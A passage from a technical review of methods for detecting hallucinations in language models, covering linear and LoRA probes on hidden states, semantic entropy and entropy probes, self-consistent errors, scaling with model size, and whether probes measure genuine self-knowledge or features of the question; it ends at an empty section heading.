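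To get training data, Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual information, and added about ten times as many prompts on general topics, famous people, citations and landmark court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to invent things. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, then picked out the entities in each response, looked them up on the web and labeled them as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues treated the last two labels as hallucinations. Each response cost about $0.70 to check. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which reuses these labels for two Llama models, reports a median of 13 or 14 labeled entities per response.

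The labels are noisy, so even a perfect detector would not get a perfect score against them. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a second test, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in text adapted from Wikipedia. The labeling system found 81% of them, but it also flagged 16% of the entities they had not changed.

The basic detector is a linear probe that reads hidden states about 95% of the way through the model's layers. It gives token number $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to an invented entity. During training, every token takes the label of its entity, which causes a problem. If a model writes "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, the labels also train the probe to flag "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore score an entity $s$ by its highest-scoring token, and gradually shift the training toward that score:

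$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i) + \omega\sum_s \ell\bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an invented entity and 0 otherwise, and the loss $\ell(y,p)$ is $-\ln p$ when $y=1$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ when $y=0$. The weight $w_i$ is ten for tokens inside entities and one for the rest, while $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. If the highest score for any token in "born in 2002" is 0.8 and the date is invented, the second sum grows by only 0.22, however low the other tokens score. If the date is right, the sum grows by 1.61, and training lowers that score.

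Obeso and colleagues also built a stronger detector with LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to a model's layers. Training these weights changes the hidden states, as training for P(IK) did, so only the linear probe measures what was in the original model.

### Results by model family

On LongFact responses from Llama-3.3-70B, the LoRA detector had an AUROC of 0.90, the linear probe 0.87, and semantic entropy 0.71. The table gives results for all five models and the share of invented entities that the LoRA detector caught when it was set to flag 10% of the genuine ones.

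| Model | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, LoRA | Invented entities caught, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 66% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 68% |

The families are not strictly comparable because Obeso and colleagues trained the two Llama detectors on about 25,000 responses from all five models, but each of the others on 2,000 responses from its own model. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy was also a weaker alternative than perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own tokens were, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.76. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise trained linear and non-linear probes on the LongFact labels for Qwen2.5-7B, and the probes clearly outperformed measures based on token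 probabilities.

The 70B model's linear probe scored only 0.01 higher than the 8B model's on LongFact and 0.03 higher on trivia, but these gaps probably understate the effect of size. When Obeso and colleagues tested each model's LoRA detector on text from all five models, the larger models' detectors did better, and every detector did worse on text from larger models. These two effects partly cancel out when a detector is used on its own model's text, as it normally is. The larger models' detectors also had more trainable weights, which may account for some of their advantage.

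Obeso and colleagues also asked the Llama models whether particular sentences in their responses contained a hallucination. The AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 on long responses. The larger model did substantially better than the smaller one. On long responses, asking the models worked much worse than reading their hidden states, but in this pair of models, asking may have improved more with size.

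### Acting before the answer is finished

The linear probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation and can score each token as the model writes it. Semantic entropy required ten sampled continuations for every entity.

Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA detector to score each token, stopping the model as soon as any token scored above 0.5 and replacing its answer with "I don't know". They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With the detector, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell, from about 212 to 96. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too great for practical use.

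The added weights can also affect the model's other abilities. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 70.9% to 63.4% when training did nothing to prevent this. Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities avoided the damage and kept the detector's AUROC at 0.89. Obeso and colleagues report anecdotally that some lightly constrained versions also wrote more cautiously, although the training had rewarded only detection and ordinary text prediction. One named the wrong referee for a match and then added that it could not confirm the name.

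Finding the exact token where an error begins is harder than flagging an entity. In Gupta and Buscaldi's test of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 2.4% of tokens began a hallucinated passage. A simple classifier distinguished these tokens from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90, but it found only 39% of them, and only 32% of the tokens it flagged were correct. A more elaborate classifier was correct for 54% of the tokens it flagged, but it found only 23% of the tokens that began a hallucinated passage. When errors are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than detections, and AUROC doesn't show this. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also notes that probes score lower when they judge each token than when they judge a whole response.

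### New domains, reasoning and text from other models

Training on long, varied responses seems to help probes detect errors in new subjects. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 on medical questions from HealthBench, which were not in the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long responses than probes trained on long responses, and extra trivia data did not close the gap. Probes trained on long responses lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia. The trivia scores are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

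More surprisingly, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 on competition mathematics, even though they had learned only to detect invented entities. This seems to conflict with the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found, although they did find transfer from trivia to math. The more varied training data may explain the difference. Length could also contribute, because Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high score. If hard problems lead to longer solutions, the detector could do fairly well from length alone.

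Errors in how facts relate to each other are a more basic problem for the method. A model may give the wrong year for a real scientist joining a real academy, or write that a real senator opposed a treaty he supported. The labeling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in these cases, but it was not designed to find such errors.

A probe that works on familiar wording may also fail when the form of a statement changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests several kinds of probe on altered versions of true and false statements and concludes that truthfulness signals rely on superficial resemblance.

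Long reasoning creates further difficulties, although its hidden states do contain relevant information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites studies in which probes predicted whether a chain of reasoning would succeed and whether an intermediate answer was correct. It also cites Mehrafarin and colleagues (2026), who recovered the right answer from the hidden states of chains that ended in a wrong one. One difficulty is choosing which of perhaps thousands of tokens a detector should use. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that adding up or averaging all the hidden states so far makes each new step count for less. After 100 steps of equal length, the latest one contributes only 1% of the average, so a new mistake barely changes it.

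The kind of task matters too. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses a score based on how hidden states change while a model writes. With Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length before answering, the score gave the strongest signal on mainly computational problems. The signal was weaker on difficult science questions that also required a lot of knowledge, possibly because long stretches of recalling facts and comparing options diluted the average.

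Detectors can work about as well on text from another model as on text from their own. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA detectors typically lost or gained only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when run on other models' responses. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B also worked about equally well whether its training text came from that model or from Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Buscaldi found that a second model's hidden states could match or beat those of the model that wrote the text at locating the start of a hallucination, even when the second model was smaller. This is useful for monitoring, because an overseer could run an open model over text from a closed one. But it also means that a successful answer probe, like a successful question-only probe, may not be measuring anything specific to the model that wrote the text.

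## Semantic entropy and the probes that estimate it

Unlike the correctness probes described so far, semantic entropy does not require answers that someone has marked right or wrong. It is based on the idea that a model's answers to a repeated question will stay the same if it has learned the answer and vary if it is guessing. To avoid repeated sampling, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to estimate the entropy from a single hidden state.

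### From ten answers to one number

In the standard method, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, the researcher samples about ten answers to the same question. A second language model checks which answers mean the same thing. Two answers match if each entails the other, meaning neither could be true without the other. Each new answer joins a group if it matches an answer already there, and otherwise starts a new one. "Paris" and "It's Paris" share a group. "Lincoln was born in February 1809" entails "Lincoln was born in 1809", but not the reverse, so they go into separate groups.

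If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $k$, that group's share is $p_k = n_k/N$, and the semantic entropy over $K$ groups is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers fell into one group, and 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, if each formed its own group.

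Ten samples give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy. A meaning that the model produces 5% of the time will be missing from 60% of ten-sample sets. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) therefore compares ten-sample estimates with values computed from 100 samples. The estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

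Semantic entropy, like a question-only probe, gives each question one score. When Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to the question about US state names were split evenly between Q and X, the entropy was 0.69 whichever letter a user saw.

### Errors that a model repeats

An entropy of 0 means that the answers all agree, but they can all be wrong. Mistral gave the wrong answer "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, for an entropy of only 0.15. At that rate, ten samples would all be "Caerleon" about 71% of the time, and the entropy would then be 0, the lowest possible value.

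A stricter threshold doesn't help, because entropy can't be lower than 0. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Filtering by semantic entropy could not bring the error rate among released answers below 15% unless the system withheld nearly every answer.

Widespread misconceptions are an obvious source of repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers had slightly higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 compared with 0.060), but semantic entropy's AUROC was only 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

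Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors more systematically. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They then tested how well several methods distinguished right answers from self-consistent errors and, in a separate comparison, from other errors. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models of 7B to 14B parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which contains science questions. The probes are small neural networks trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

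| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Output probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Answer probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Answer probe, other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The way Tan and colleagues selected errors nearly guarantees the very poor result in the first row. They picked errors on which the samples agreed, so right answers could hardly have lower entropy. The results for the probes are more informative. The probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, but still much better than chance. Their AUROCs are higher than those that Orgad and colleagues found for consistent errors on trivia, probably because Orgad's probes also had to separate those errors from other errors.

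A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, since different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B made self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Tan and colleagues ran a second model over the first one's answers and combined probes on both. Using Llama-3.1-70B as the second model raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.83 to 0.88. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave no weight to the 7B model's hidden states. In that case a stronger model is checking a weaker one, which is useful but isn't self-knowledge, and it won't be available for the strongest models.

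### Training a probe on entropy

To train their probes, Kossen and colleagues first had a model give its most likely answer to each question and saved the hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the semantic entropy, and labeled it high or low. The cutoff $\gamma$ is the one that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}\bigl(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}}\bigr)^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}\bigl(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}}\bigr)^2\right]$$

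Here $H_j$ is the entropy for question $j$, and $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of the two groups. For four questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, the cutoff falls between 0.3 and 0.9, where the sum is 0.225, compared with 0.72 and 0.42 for the other two possible cuts. The exact rule matters little, since splitting the questions in half worked almost as well.

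A linear classifier then learns to predict the label from the hidden state. This does not require knowing the right answers, so one could train such a probe on any suitable questions, including ones that nobody can answer. The sampling still takes a lot of compute, but it is needed only for training. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training examples, which takes 20,000 sampled answers. The trained probe then scores each new question with almost no extra compute.

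The probes used the hidden state at either the last token of the question or the last token of the answer. Both worked, but the answer token worked slightly better. On short answers, probes at that token distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, and later layers generally did better. When models answered in full sentences, the best layers were more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mainly predict the next token, which in a sentence may have little to do with the uncertain fact.

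Kossen and colleagues also checked that the probes respond when the model's uncertainty changes. They gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions along with a passage containing the answer. The average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although its training had included no such passages.

### Entropy labels compared with correctness labels

Predicting entropy is useful here only if it helps predict errors. Kossen and colleagues compared their entropy probes with linear probes trained directly on correctness, using TriviaQA and three other question datasets. The table shows the entropy probe's AUROC for detecting wrong answers minus the correctness probe's, with standard errors. In the last column, each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the others.

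| Model | Answers | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | short | +0.021 ± 0.008 | +0.099 ± 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | short | +0.028 ± 0.014 | +0.105 ± 0.035 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | −0.005 ± 0.026 | +0.077 ± 0.013 |
| Llama-2-70B | short | +0.013 ± 0.007 | +0.079 ± 0.030 |
| Llama-2-70B | sentence | −0.019 ± 0.075 | +0.022 ± 0.004 |
| Llama-3-70B | sentence | −0.020 ± 0.021 | +0.062 ± 0.019 |

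On familiar questions, the two kinds of probe performed about equally well, even though the entropy probes were trained without correct answers. On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probes did better for every model. Neither kind performed as well as semantic entropy computed from samples.

Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better transfer. The first is that entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world and on labels that are sometimes noisy. Their probes did predict entropy more accurately than correctness, which supports this explanation. The second is that a correctness probe can learn shortcuts. If a model is good at sports questions and bad at chemistry, the probe can do well by recognizing the topic, but this won't help on a dataset that covers neither subject.

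Both reasons are plausible, but entropy probes can also rely on shortcuts. Kossen and colleagues noticed that the probe for Llama-2-7B did suspiciously well on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, even in early layers. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have only a couple of possible meanings, so they tend to have low entropy. The probe could score well just by recognizing the form of the question.

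### Later tests

Later work gives less support to the claim that entropy labels transfer better. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) tested five models of 2B to 8B parameters on 20 pairs of training and test datasets. They mainly evaluated a new correctness probe that reads all layers at once. Its AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was 15% to 45% higher than that of entropy probes, but only 1% to 6% higher than that of an ordinary linear correctness probe on the last layer. The ordinary correctness probe must therefore have transferred much better than the entropy probes, the opposite of the earlier result.

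The choice of datasets may explain part of the conflict. One of Suresh and colleagues' datasets asks about the casts of films. A model that knows a cast well might name a different correct actor each time, so high entropy would not indicate an error.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *ICR Probe* that entropy probes and correctness probes differed little in how well they transferred. Across three models of 7B to 9B, moving to a new dataset reduced the AUROC by an average of 11.7% for entropy probes and 10.2% for correctness probes. On familiar datasets, the correctness probe did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. However, the correctness probe was a small neural network and Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes were linear, so the difference in training labels may not account for the whole gap.

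Phillips and colleagues made a fairer comparison on familiar datasets, using linear question-only probes for both kinds of label. Probes trained on correctness labels again did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all on BioASQ. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

The strongest remaining argument for entropy probes is that they can be trained without correct answers, which matters for overseeing models on questions that people can't check. But a probe trained on entropy learns to label repeated errors the same way as reliable knowledge, because semantic entropy is low for both. A probe trained on correctness labels has at least a chance to learn the difference. Among trivia questions on which Qwen3 4B had an entropy of 0, Phillips and colleagues' correctness probe often gave wrong answers a higher risk than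 right ones.

That suggests using both signals. On trivia, Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.84 with semantic entropy, 0.89 with the correctness probe and 0.91 with both. Phillips and colleagues recommend the combination in general, but across their four models and three datasets, adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only 5 of 12 cases, all with Qwen or Gemma.

### Semantic entropy at different sizes

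Few studies measure semantic entropy at several sizes of one model family, and there is even less evidence on entropy probes. Kossen and colleagues compare only one pair of sizes, Llama-2 at 7B and 70B. On short answers from unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probe's advantage over correctness probes was 0.077 for the smaller model and 0.079 for the larger. Both kinds of probe may still have improved with size, since equal improvements would leave the advantage unchanged.

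*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested semantic entropy on two pairs of reasoning models, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. The AUROCs show no steady trend.

| Questions | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

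Semantic entropy did better in the larger model in only two of the six comparisons, while the same models' stated confidence improved with size in all six. Each test had at most 300 questions, so the difference in any one comparison is uncertain, but there is no sign that semantic entropy improves faster with size than stated confidence does.

Models that also take images show a similar pattern. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares twelve of them and finds that model family, size and generation have only a limited effect on AUROC, and that the choice of uncertainty estimation method matters more.

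Instruction tuning complicates comparisons here too. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that certainty is a worse guide to hallucination in instruction-tuned models. Answer style may also matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why agreement among samples should match accuracy in base models that answer briefly, but the theory doesn't predict this for instruction-tuned models or models that reason step by step.

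Some evidence suggests that larger models' errors are more uniform. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false or unsupported claims in long responses from four Qwen3 models. For the first such claim in a run, average entropy fell from 0.37 at 0.6B to 0.26 at 8B. For the claims that followed directly, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Entropy on good claims may have fallen as well, so these averages don't show that it became worse at separating good claims from bad ones.

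Tan and colleagues' error counts are more worrying. Across five Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B and four Llama models from 1B to 70B, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Suppose a small model makes 40 varied errors and 10 self-consistent ones per hundred questions, and a larger model makes 10 of each. The larger model is far more accurate, but repeated sampling can't detect 50% of its errors, compared with 20% of the small model's.

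## Whether probes read self-knowledge or features of the question

A question-only probe can predict a model's errors without reading anything specific to that model. Most models would get the birth date of a minor nineteenth-century politician wrong, so a probe could do well by learning to recognize obscure names. The signal counts as self-knowledge only if it separates the obscure facts that this model has learned from those it hasn't. Cencerrado and colleagues' text-based predictor beat their hidden-state direction on trivia for most models, an early sign that the distinction matters.

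### How much the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured this effect with a text encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, so it stores very few facts. The researchers trained a classifier on its vectors to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states, but it reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

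Some of the clues are mundane, such as the question's topic or a two-choice format, which makes guessing easier. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any model that names another of his fields is marked wrong.

Seo and colleagues then removed two-choice questions from some datasets, and for others they tested on topics absent from training. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, testing on new topics lowered the encoder's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.58 and the probe's from 0.89 to 0.70. The table shows results with these controls for two sizes of Llama 3. The probe is a small neural network, and its lead is its AUROC minus the encoder's.

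| Dataset | Control | Probe, 8B | Lead, 8B | Probe, 70B | Lead, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | new topics | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Mintaka | new topics, no two-choice questions | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA | no two-choice questions | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Explain (long answers) | new topics | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The probe's AUROC was slightly lower for the 70B model on all four datasets, but the probe's lead over the encoder was larger on three of them. The leads suggest that self-knowledge barely changed with size, though the AUROC alone might suggest that it declined.

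The probe's lead over a tiny encoder probably overstates how much the probe reads about the model itself, because the encoder may miss signs of difficulty that any large model would pick up. A stricter test compares the probe with one trained on another large model.

### Predicting one model's success from another model

*Generalized Correctness Models* makes a similar comparison with fine-tuned models. Given only the questions from MMLU, Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. But this result is a weak test of self-knowledge, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be just as accurate.

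Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a better test with probes. They used three instruction-tuned models of similar size: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each one, they trained linear probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe read the model's own hidden states at the end of the question. The others read the hidden states of the other two models, or of an 8B text encoder, for the same question. If $h_A$ is model A's hidden state and $y_A$ records whether A's answer is right, the advantage of reading A itself is

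$$\text{gap}_A = \mathrm{AUROC}(h_A \to y_A) - \max_{B \ne A}\,\mathrm{AUROC}(h_B \to y_A)$$

The table shows this gap, averaged over layers. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. MATH contains competition problems and GSM1K contains grade-school word problems.

| Model | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | all | +0.017* | +0.018* | +0.021* | −0.006 | −0.025 |
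| | models disagree | +0.023* | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| | models disagree | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| | models disagree | +0.016* | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 | −0.060 |

On the full test sets, Gemma was the only model whose own hidden states had an advantage. Its hidden states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' success on factual questions, so they may just represent questions better.

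However, any two of these models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If Llama's hidden states show that Llama knows an answer, they also help predict that Qwen will know it. Both models could therefore have private self-knowledge without either one having an advantage. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, each model's own hidden states had a significant advantage in all three factual datasets.

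The advantage is small, and the reported figures imply that the models' own probes found little signal on these questions, with AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57. Averaging over layers hides some of the advantage. It was near zero in early layers, became reliably positive 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and was 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer.

Part of the gap may also come from systematic errors by the other model's probe. During training, signs that Llama will answer correctly are good evidence that Qwen will too, but on questions where the two models disagree, the same signs predict the wrong result. This supports the claim that some private information exists, though it makes the gap a poor measure of how much.

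On mathematics there was no advantage even when the models disagreed. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem determines its difficulty, and that any capable model can represent this structure. Another possible reason is that the models could write up to 2,048 tokens on mathematics but only 32 on factual questions, so more of the outcome may have depended on what happened after the probe's reading. The GSM1K results are also noisy, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

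Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-32B. On the full test sets of all five datasets, the smaller models' hidden states predicted its success slightly better than its own hidden states did. On factual questions where the models disagreed, its own hidden states had an advantage of 0.000, 0.022 and 0.015, no larger than for the 7B to 9B models. One larger model from a different generation can't establish a trend, but these results show no sign that private self-knowledge grows with size.

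### Recall and truth

Much of the signal in question-only probes seems to come from how familiar the names and concepts in a question are. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and gave the model only those. On the factual datasets, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance AUROC. They kept 76% on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" indicates a harder topic, but none on GSM1K, where a phrase like "savings account" indicates very little about difficulty.

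Familiarity can be specific to a model, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may write that he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination occurs when a model has learned almost nothing about a person but names a plausible city anyway.

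They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, 12,293 questions in all. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking, the change is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

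This change is 0 if blocking the name has no effect and 0.69 if the probabilities with and without blocking have no overlap. Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its change exceeded the average for right answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows how well different signals separated Llama's right answers from each kind of hallucination, in AUROC.

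| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues explain the difference by how models recall facts. Early layers add what the model has learned about a person to the hidden state at the name, and middle layers copy it to the end of the prompt. If the model has learned a lot about the person, the hidden state at the end of the prompt becomes specific to that person, whether or not the answer is right. If it has learned little, little is copied, and the hidden states for different people stay similar because they mostly reflect the wording of the prompt. A probe can easily tell these two cases apart, but that shows only that the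 model has recalled something about the person. When the prompt asks where Obama was born, the model recalls information about him whether it gives the right answer, "Honolulu", or a wrong one, "Chicago".

Some of this result follows from the sorting method, which defines associated hallucinations as errors that depend on the name about as much as right answers do. But Cheang and colleagues also disrupted the hidden states directly, without blocking attention, and again found that associated hallucinations resembled right answers. An AUROC of 0.69 is still clearly better than chance, so there may be some signal of truth beyond recall. Their analysis concerns the end of the prompt, before the model has written an answer. Tan and colleagues' answer probes reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, which are probably a similar group.

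Associated hallucinations are more common in answers about famous people. They accounted for 14% of Llama's answers about the most-viewed people (about 29% of its errors in that group) and 1% of its answers about the least-viewed (about 1% of its errors). Users presumably ask more often about famous people, so tests full of obscure names may make probes look more useful than they would be in practice.

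Training a model to decline questions has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, and it then refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among those it had answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for that kind of question only to 33%.

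A probe may also read what the model believes. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) tests probes on cases where a model's judgment of an answer conflicts with the truth. Probes trained on correctness usually gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that it rejected. A probe that reads the model's beliefs does measure a kind of self-knowledge, but an overseer can't use it to catch errors the model believes.

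### More realistic false statements

Probes have been tested on ready-made statements that are easier to classify than those they would be used on in practice. Azaria and Mitchell made many of their false statements by random substitution, which produced claims such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* replaces these with false statements to which the model assigns about the same probability as the true ones. It also drops facts the model probably doesn't know. For Llama 2 7B, the probe's best average accuracy was 0.83 on the old statements and 0.77 on the new ones, where guessing would give 0.50.

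The paper then uses answers that the model wrote itself. Llama answered each trivia question ten times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right about half the time. On these, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.59. Right and wrong answers come from the same questions, so recognizing a hard question doesn't help. The accuracy may be low partly because the probe reads the last token, where Orgad and colleagues found probes to be less accurate than at the exact answer. The paper tests only two models of about 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether larger ones would do better.

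### How the representation of difficulty changes with size

Lugoloobi and Russell's probes for problem difficulty show what a probe can learn from the question alone, because each problem's difficulty score was the same for all 60 models. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rankings for instruction-tuned models in two families.

| Model | Competition math (human difficulty) | Programming contests (human difficulty) | GSM8K (model difficulty) |
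|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The Llama models improve steadily with size on all three sets. The Qwen models improve clearly only on programming, and even there not with every increase in size. Across all the models, programming has the strongest trend, with an exponent of 0.066, so a tenfold increase in size closes about 14% of the gap to a perfect correlation. Size explains only 40% of the variation in this gap for competition mathematics and 12% for GSM8K (both on a logarithmic scale).

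These gains are modest, but so are many of the gains reported for correctness probes. An improvement of 0.03 between an 8B and a 70B model could come entirely from better recognition of hard questions.

Further training can also change what a probe reads. Lugoloobi and Russell used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and fitted new probes as the model improved. Probes for human difficulty stayed accurate or got better, but probes for model-based difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in early and middle layers.

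### The case for probes

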